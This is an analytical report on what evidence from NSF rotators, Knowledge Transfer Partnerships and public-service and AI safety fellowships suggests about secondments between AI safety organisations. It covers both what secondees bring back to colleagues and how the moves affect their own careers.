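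A few rotators moved to another university after leaving NSF. Their former colleagues' average funding hardly changed, while their new colleagues' almost doubled, from $54,577 to $101,747. NSF staff were therefore not simply favouring departments that had lent them somebody. But either advice or lobbying could explain the increase, since rotators would presumably advise or lobby for their current colleagues rather than their former ones.

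The timing in Hoenen and Kolympiris provides better support. New professors' funding rose in the first year after the return, when NSF's rules still barred the rotator from negotiating with the agency on anyone's behalf. Together with the interviews and the similar quality of the research, this makes shared knowledge the most likely explanation for most of the gain. These data would not show whether someone privately recommended a colleague, so they cannot completely rule out that explanation.

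### Graduates placed in companies, and new recruits

Britain's Knowledge Transfer Partnerships, which began more than 45 years ago, place recent graduates in businesses instead of seconding existing staff. A university employs each graduate, known as an associate, who works mainly inside the business on a project that usually lasts one to three years. An academic supervises the associate for about half a day a week. The business pays part of the cost and a government grant covers the rest. Associates have no earlier job to return to, and many stay on at the business.

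The consultancy SQW carried out Innovate UK's *Knowledge Transfer Partnerships Evaluation* (2023), which covers just over 2,100 projects completed between 2010 and 2020. Using difference-in-differences, SQW found that participating businesses increased their turnover and staff numbers faster than non-participants, both during the project and for three years afterwards, but it found no significant effect on productivity.

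The evaluation's survey of 93 academics is more relevant to secondments. 92 per cent said they understood industry's problems better, 81 per cent said they had developed research that was more relevant to industry, and 75 per cent said the same of their teaching. These academics had stayed at their universities and learned through the associate, as a supervisor might learn from a co-funded doctoral student at an AI company. They were giving their own opinions of a scheme that had paid them, and Innovate UK both runs the scheme and commissioned the evaluation. SQW tried to survey businesses that had been rejected or had withdrawn, but too few replied.

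Of the 2,774 projects approved under the scheme in those years, 620 never started or closed early without a final report. Preparing a proposal could take months and recruiting the associate up to nine more, and by then the business sometimes had other priorities. Successful projects tended to have a detailed plan, drawn up after the grant was awarded, and a senior person in the business who took responsibility for the work.

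Research on whether new hires teach their colleagues has produced mixed results. Kolympiris and colleagues cite work by Slavova and others in which academics who moved between universities helped their new colleagues. Agrawal and others found no such benefit from hiring stars. Hoenen and Kolympiris cite two studies of highly accomplished scientists. Waldinger found that these scientists had no effect on others in the same department, while Borjas and Doran found a negative effect. None of this research compares recruits with returning secondees in the same organisation, so the claim that secondment is the better way to acquire tacit knowledge still rests mainly on theory.

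Part-time outside work may help colleagues too. Kolympiris and colleagues describe a study by Brogaard and others of professors who edited academic journals while keeping their university jobs. During an editor's term, their university colleagues published much more in the journal, and those papers were of high quality. But many rotators had sat on NSF's review panels before their secondments, and their colleagues seem to have gained nothing from that. People probably learn much less from occasional visits to a host than from a regular job there.

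### How much of this applies to AI safety

No published study seems to have followed the colleagues of people returning from AI safety secondments. In the closest equivalent to the NSF result, a university researcher would spend two years at UK AISI and then help colleagues win AISI grants. This would benefit the university but might not benefit the field.

However, both studies measured money from the host itself. Hoenen and Kolympiris estimate that new professors receive about $49 million a year from NSF because of rotators, out of about $4.5 billion in research grants. NSF's budget does not grow when a rotator goes home, so other scientists must have received that much less. This would still benefit science if the money went to better projects, but the grants that rotators' colleagues won led to about as many papers and citations as other people's. That result counts against favouritism,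 but it also gives no sign that NSF got better research for its money.

Knowledge of how to test an AI model is different, because two organisations can use the same method without either losing anything. If a METR researcher returned from a government institute with a quicker way to tell whether a model had recognised a test, every evaluator could adopt it. In this respect the NSF studies may underestimate what a secondment could do for AI safety, but they do not demonstrate it. Rotators did a different job at NSF from the one they did at home, whereas most seconded model testers would do similar work in both places. Kolympiris and colleagues call for research on people in that position.

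Confidentiality is likely to reduce the benefit. NSF wants rotators to tell their colleagues how the agency works, but an AI company would let a returning secondee say much less about its unreleased models or security. A secondee could probably still help colleagues frame their work, for example by explaining what a test report must contain before a company's engineers will act on it. They could often also describe the process, such as how late in a model's development outside findings can still change anything. Advice on which problems to study is more likely to depend on secrets, because it may come from what the person saw of the company's plans. Neither study estimates how much of the rotators' effect came from each kind of help, so we don't know how much of the benefit would be lost.

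What secondees learn may also go out of date faster in AI safety than it did at NSF, where rotators' advice apparently lost much of its value within about two years. AI models change much faster than a funding agency does. A technique for testing one generation of models could be useless for the next, although knowing how a company decides to release a model would probably stay useful for longer.

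Finally, AI safety organisations are small and young. The departments that Kolympiris and colleagues studied had 33 academics on average, so a returning rotator had several people to help. Technical safety organisations are usually much smaller. UK AISI has existed only since 2023, so none of its staff have had time to build the long relationships that made rotators useful to their home departments.

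### Using what a returner knows

These findings are a reasonable starting point for planning, as long as the organisers don't treat them as proven rules for AI safety.

The person to send is someone colleagues already ask for advice and who works on the same problems. This is a more practical test than length of service in a field where few people have spent six years with one employer. Skill at helping others probably matters too. Hoenen and Kolympiris scored rotators by how warmly their doctoral students thanked them in dissertations. New professors in departments with the most helpful tenth of rotators raised $1.14 million over five years, compared with $0.68 million for the rest. The researchers did not test whether chance or better departments could explain the gap, but managers can easily ask junior staff who is good at helping them.

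Unfortunately, this description also fits the experienced supervisors whom AI safety organisations find hardest to spare. An organisation that cannot cover for such a person might instead send a good researcher one level below, and accept that it will probably learn less.

If the main purpose is to bring knowledge home, the secondment should last at least 18 months. The home organisation should assume that its other staff will learn almost nothing from a loan of a year or less, unless it has a specific reason to expect otherwise. On that assumption, a one-year loan without cover needs a host value of 1.2 to break even, not the 0.9 calculated earlier. A two-year loan that brings back knowledge worth three months of work breaks even at (24 − 3) ÷ 22, or about 0.95. Shorter loans can still be worthwhile for the work the person does at the host.

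In AI, something a person learns in the second month of a long secondment may be out of date by the twenty-fourth. To help with this, the secondment agreement could let the person spend an afternoon each month with their old team, discussing whatever the host has cleared for sharing. The experience of the journal editors' colleagues suggests that people can learn from someone who is still in the outside job.

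Before a secondee returns, the home organisation should decide who will learn from them. The best candidates work on related problems but do not yet have the secondee's new knowledge. They may include senior staff, since the colleagues in the first NSF study already had long careers. If the organisation is about to recruit junior researchers, it should try to have them in post by the time the secondee returns, because the new professors who arrived a year or two later seem to have benefited less.

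The returner's first year back is the most valuable, but a backlog of ordinary work can easily fill it. A manager could reserve a day a week for the returner to help colleagues with their current work. Someone back from a government institute might tell a colleague who is designing a test which results officials would find unconvincing. A talk to the whole staff is a useful introduction, but the rotators gave most of their help in individual meetings. The returner should start with anything that will soon go out of date, such as how new testing software behaves, and write it down if the host permits. After two years, the organisation should check the advice with someone who has worked at the host more recently.

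Small organisations could share a returner. A non-profit with nine staff may have only two people who need the advice, while a dozen more work at other organisations nearby. A safety organisation that wants better tests has much less reason to keep such advice to itself than a university that hopes a rotator's advice will win it more grants. The secondment's funder could pay for the returner to spend part of their first year back helping other teams.

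Such a funder could also produce the missing evidence. Before anyone leaves, it would choose a measure that does not depend on the host's money, such as how many serious planted flaws a team finds in a model, and test the team on it. It would test the team again a year after the secondee returns, along with a similar team that had lent nobody. If more organisations wanted to lend someone than the scheme could fund, the funder could draw lots to decide who went first. The teams still waiting would be a fairer comparison group than any researchers could assemble afterwards.

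## What a temporary move does to a career

There is less evidence on how secondments affect the careers of people who take them than on colleagues' grants, and much of it comes from fellowships rather than secondments. It is also easy to misread, because people who volunteer for a temporary move already differ from those who stay.

### Who volunteers

The clearest example is the National Science Foundation's rotators. Kolympiris et al. compared 37 rotators with 247 colleagues in the same departments. In the five years before leaving, the rotators published an average of 8.59 articles, while their colleagues published 23.18. Earlier in their careers, the rotators had published slightly more than their colleagues, averaging 39.97 articles to 32.47.

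The rotators went from about 2.4 articles a year to 1.7, while their colleagues went from about 2.2 to 4.6. The earlier rates are rough estimates, calculated by dividing each group's earlier articles by the years since its members finished their doctorates.

A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore mislead. If the rotators went back to publishing 2.4 articles a year after their secondments, their output would appear to have risen by 40 per cent, although they would only have returned to their old rate. Comparing them with their colleagues after the secondment would mislead in the opposite direction. If both groups carried on as before, the rotators would publish about three articles a year fewer, and the NSF could easily be blamed for a gap that already existed. Difference-in-differences would not solve this, because the two groups were already on different trends.

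It is not clear why the rotators had slowed down. They raised more money from the NSF than their colleagues in those five years ($714,180 each, compared with $302,485). Fewer of them held administrative posts, so running a department is an unlikely explanation. In interviews, rotators mostly said they had wanted to learn how the NSF worked and to influence the direction of their science. Some may also have finished a long project and been ready for a change.

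Kolympiris and colleagues also built a statistical model of who becomes a rotator. Other things being equal, academics were more likely to go if they were women, were senior, had larger NSF grants or had published less.

The interviews suggest that people who rotate usually do less of their own research, at least in the short term. The study measured colleagues' grants rather than what the rotators published after returning, so it does not show how much less research they did or for how long. It was also unlikely to find an effect on promotion, because nearly all the rotators were already full professors.

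A temporary move is riskier for a younger AI safety researcher than for a professor with tenure. A younger researcher who spends a year at a company and publishes nothing may find it harder to get a university post afterwards, even if the work was excellent.

Tenure may also help explain why almost all rotators go back to the university that lent them. They have a secure job to return to, whereas an engineer at a three-year-old non-profit has much weaker reasons to go back.

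### Fellowships in government

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a long-established fellowship that places scientists and engineers in the US government. According to the fellowship's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*, about half of each year's fellows stay in policy afterwards, a quarter return to their previous field and a quarter try something new. Those who return to their field may not return to their old employer.

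The figure is much higher for the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in technology policy jobs. More than 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). But that figure comes from a recruitment notice, and the two programmes attract different people. Horizon presents itself as the start of a career in public service, whereas many AAAS fellows are scientists who want to see how government works before deciding what to do next.

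Three other American schemes had far lower figures. Sarah Schacht followed 438 former fellows of Code for America, FUSE Corps and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, which bring technical people into government for a year or two. Only 76 of them, or 17 per cent, were working in government two jobs later, according to FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. The true share could be somewhat higher, because a surprising number of former fellows had left no trace online within a year.

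Schacht suggested that so few stayed partly because the schemes advertised themselves as a "tour of duty", which may have appealed to people who wanted a break from their usual careers. Those who did want to stay often started looking for a job too late, and should have begun six to eight months before the fellowship ended. About a fifth of the fellows became suppliers to the government within two years, and Schacht recommended a waiting period before they could do so. AI safety could face the same problem if someone spent a year at a government institute and then founded a company to sell it tests.

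None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done otherwise. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) comes much closer. It follows 2,141 people who applied to four public service fellowships in the United States, including the Presidential Management Fellows. Some became fellows, and the others were finalists who did not receive an offer or a placement. Both groups' job histories come from public professional profiles and run from ten years before the application to up to nine years after it.

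In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government. The gap narrowed over time but was still there eight years after the fellowship began. The programmes changed where people worked, but fellows were no more likely than finalists to have a job. Finalists more often went into universities, consulting, law or other private business.

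But 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point. A programme that counted only its own alumni would have taken credit for many people who could have worked in government without it.

This study has weaknesses too. Whoever chose the fellows may have noticed a commitment to public service that does not appear on a CV. Some agencies can also hire fellows directly when the programme ends, so part of the effect may come from easier hiring rather than from what fellows learned. This hardly matters to someone designing a scheme, since an easier route into a job is also a benefit. Linos and colleagues measured employment and further study, so their results do not show whether fellows earned more or were promoted faster.

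### Researchers placed outside universities

TDR, a research programme based at the World Health Organization, places researchers with drug companies and research organisations for about a year to learn how to run clinical trials. Most of these researchers come from Africa. *From fellows to leaders* describes a 2025 survey of people who had completed this fellowship since 1999. Of the 88 who replied, 62 (70.5 per cent) lived in their country of citizenship. About a third worked at universities and a quarter at national research institutes.

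These results are encouraging for a scheme that aims to strengthen research in poorer countries, but they depend on who replied. TDR's database listed 126 living former fellows, and 38 of them are missing from the results. The share living in their home countries would be 49 per cent if all 38 had moved abroad and 79 per cent if none had. Fellows living in their home countries may also not have gone back to the same employer.

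Canada's Health System Impact Fellowship places researchers inside health organisations. *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* covers 87 former fellows whose jobs the evaluators could trace. After the fellowship, 37 per cent worked in universities and 29 per cent in the public sector. Half of those in universities were already assistant or associate professors, so time in a health organisation evidently did not rule out an academic career. The evaluation had no comparison group, though, and the fellowship may have chosen people who would have become professors anyway.

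| Scheme | People covered | Comparison group | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF rotators | Academics on loan | None for later careers | Almost all returned to their universities |
| AAAS policy fellowships | Each year's fellows | None | About half stayed in policy and a quarter returned to their old field |
| Horizon Fellowship | Alumni | None | Over 90 per cent took policy or government jobs |
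| Code for America, FUSE Corps and Presidential Innovation Fellows | 438 fellows | None | 17 per cent were in government two jobs later |
| Four US public service fellowships | 2,141 fellows and finalists | Finalists | Fellows were 30 points more likely to be in government a year later |
| TDR fellowship | 88 fellows who replied | None | 70.5 per cent lived in their country of citizenship |
| Health System Impact Fellowship | 87 fellows | None | 37 per cent were in universities and 29 per cent in the public sector |

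The percentages can't be used to rank the schemes, because each scheme counted a different outcome at a different time. Horizon's figure would probably be lower if it counted only people still in government two jobs later.

Schemes for researchers who keep their existing jobs resemble secondments more closely. They include the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie Staff Exchanges, the Royal Society's Industry Fellowships and the policy fellowships of UKRI, Britain's main public research funder. Anyone planning a scheme for AI safety could ask these funders what they know about participants' later careers.

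### What MATS and LASR alumni do next

The career figures for AI safety come from training programmes. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its participants before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10 per cent founded organisations. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London in which small teams each write a research paper, reports that 90 per cent of its participants went on to work in the field. Its alumni have gone to UK AISI, Apollo Research and OpenAI, among other places, and some are doing safety research for a doctorate.

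According to these figures, people who complete the programmes usually find a place in the field, but the programmes may not be the reason. Many such fellowships are extremely selective, and selection alone could produce high figures. LASR also recommends its programme to people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year, so most of its participants already want the career it counts as a success.

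The counting also has problems. LASR gives its 90 per cent figure in an advertisement for new applicants, without stating the number of alumni or the date it checked. Former participants with good jobs are probably easier to find and more willing to reply.

The share of alumni who work in AI safety does not by itself measure a programme's effect on their careers. Suppose that 80 out of 100 alumni work in the field. If 60 out of 100 similar people who narrowly missed a place also do, the programme accounts for 20 of the 80. If only 30 do, it accounts for 50.

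MATS has tried to estimate this difference. In a 2024 report, it concluded that the programme had considerably changed what its alumni went on to do. The report used a survey answered by 72 alumni of the first four programmes, just under half of the total. This is better than counting jobs because it at least addresses what would have happened otherwise. But people are poor judges of what they would have done without the programme, and someone who has just found a good job is likely to credit the programme that came before it. A follow-up of MATS's rejected finalists would be more convincing.

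A programme may benefit its participants more than it benefits the field. If employers have supervisors for only 50 junior researchers, a programme that helps its alumni win 20 of those jobs mainly changes who gets them. The field still gains if the alumni are better than the people they displace, or if employers can choose faster because the programme has already tested the candidates. Secondments of experienced people avoid much of this problem, since few applicants are competing for the same work.

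### Moves that become permanent

Some people never return from a temporary assignment. In April 2024 Conrad Stosz, the director of AI at the White House budget office, joined the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) on such an assignment. In August he announced that he had taken a permanent job there as head of policy, according to MeriTalk (2024).

The institute benefited from this. It was less than a year old, and it gained someone who had helped shape the president's executive order on AI and the government's rules for its own use of the technology. Both sides also had four months to see whether the arrangement worked, which is a much better test than an interview. The budget office lost its AI director and had little time to learn anything from the assignment, but he stayed in the US government, so an official responsible for both offices might reasonably have been pleased.

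Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in the autumn of 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment would probably strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that he returned to a previous position at GCHQ in August 2026 and that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI, replaced him.

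Neither article calls Beaumont's time at the institute a secondment, and he may have had no formal right to return, but in practice it worked much like one. GCHQ got back someone who had run a civilian institute that tests frontier models and presumably knows which of its staff to call. UK AISI credited him with guiding it through rapid growth. But it also had three directors in about a year, counting Beaumont's predecessor, Oliver Ilott, and that much turnover would be hard on any young organisation.

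Whether it is good for someone to stay at the host depends on what the scheme is for. Horizon wants to bring new people into policy and government, so it can advertise that over 90 per cent of its alumni stay there. If 90 per cent of secondees stayed at their hosts, home organisations would soon stop lending staff.

Someone who stays with the host has usually found a job they prefer, and the host gains a colleague it already knows, so the home organisation bears the loss. The effect on AI safety as a whole depends on what the person does next. A METR researcher who stayed at UK AISI would still be testing models, but one who went to an AI company and ended up improving its products would be a loss to safety research, even if their career went well.

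A funder should therefore decide what counts as success before the first placement. If the purpose is to bring knowledge back to the home organisation, the funder should count it as a failure of the scheme when someone stays at the host, even if that person is thriving. If the purpose is to move underused specialists to places that need them more, staying may be the best possible result. The funder could then ask the host to pay for the home organisation's search for a successor, which would be fairer than leaving the home organisation with the whole cost.

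### What a scheme should record

A scheme's records should cover at least five years before the placement. The rotators' history shows that a single year is not enough to reveal whether someone was already slowing down. The records should include tools, tests and people supervised as well as papers, because an evaluator's best work may be a confidential test report. They should also include the person's job, pay and reasons for going, and whether the person expects to come back.

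During the placement, the scheme could borrow from the AAAS fellowships at USAID, then the US government's aid agency. That programme had 133 fellows between 2018 and 2022. According to USAID's *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report*, each fellow wrote a plan at the start and reports in the middle and at the end of the year, and the host wrote a separate year-end report. A programme manager also held an hour-long meeting with each fellow and host once a year, first with the host's mentor alone, then with both together, then with the fellow alone. This order would suit a secondment too, because secondees may not complain about a host who is in the room. The home manager should have a similar conversation with the secondee at least six months before the placement ends, while both still have time to plan the return.

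A short questionnaire is enough afterwards. UKRI's *Analysis of Fellowship Questionnaires 2021* (2021) covers research fellows in physics and astronomy and includes their employer, type of contract, occupation and salary. All six had permanent jobs at the organisation where they had held the fellowship. A secondment scheme could ask for the same details one, three and five years after the placement, and ask whether the home organisation gave the person the job it had promised. Without the one-year check, somebody who comes back and resigns three months later would count as a successful return.

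Applicants who narrowly missed selection are the most practical comparison group. They wanted to go, and the selectors rated them nearly as highly as the people they chose. The scheme has to keep their scores and ask all applicants, when they apply, for permission to contact them later. It should also record why each unsuccessful applicant did not go. Someone whose employer refused to release them may be unusually valuable at home, and someone who withdrew may have had a better offer. Neither should be grouped with applicants the selectors rejected.

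The two groups should also come from the same years. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* compares 189 former fellows of an American cancer research scheme with 52 applicants who reached the interview stage but did not take part. The fellows finished their postdoctoral work between 1987 and 2024, whereas 92 per cent of the others finished theirs after 2009. If more of the fellows now hold senior posts, that is partly because many of them have had longer to reach them.

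Public profiles, which Linos and colleagues used, let a scheme follow people who never answer questionnaires. They work less well for security specialists such as Beaumont, who has little presence online, as is common among people who have worked in intelligence. A scheme that relied only on profiles would tend to lose track of people who went into the most sensitive government work.

A small scheme will still provide little evidence by itself. If eight out of ten secondees were working in AI safety three years later, compared with five out of ten applicants who narrowly missed a place, chance could easily explain the gap. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 40 people in each group. Few organisations will second that many people in a decade, so funders would need to agree on one questionnaire and pool the answers from all their schemes.
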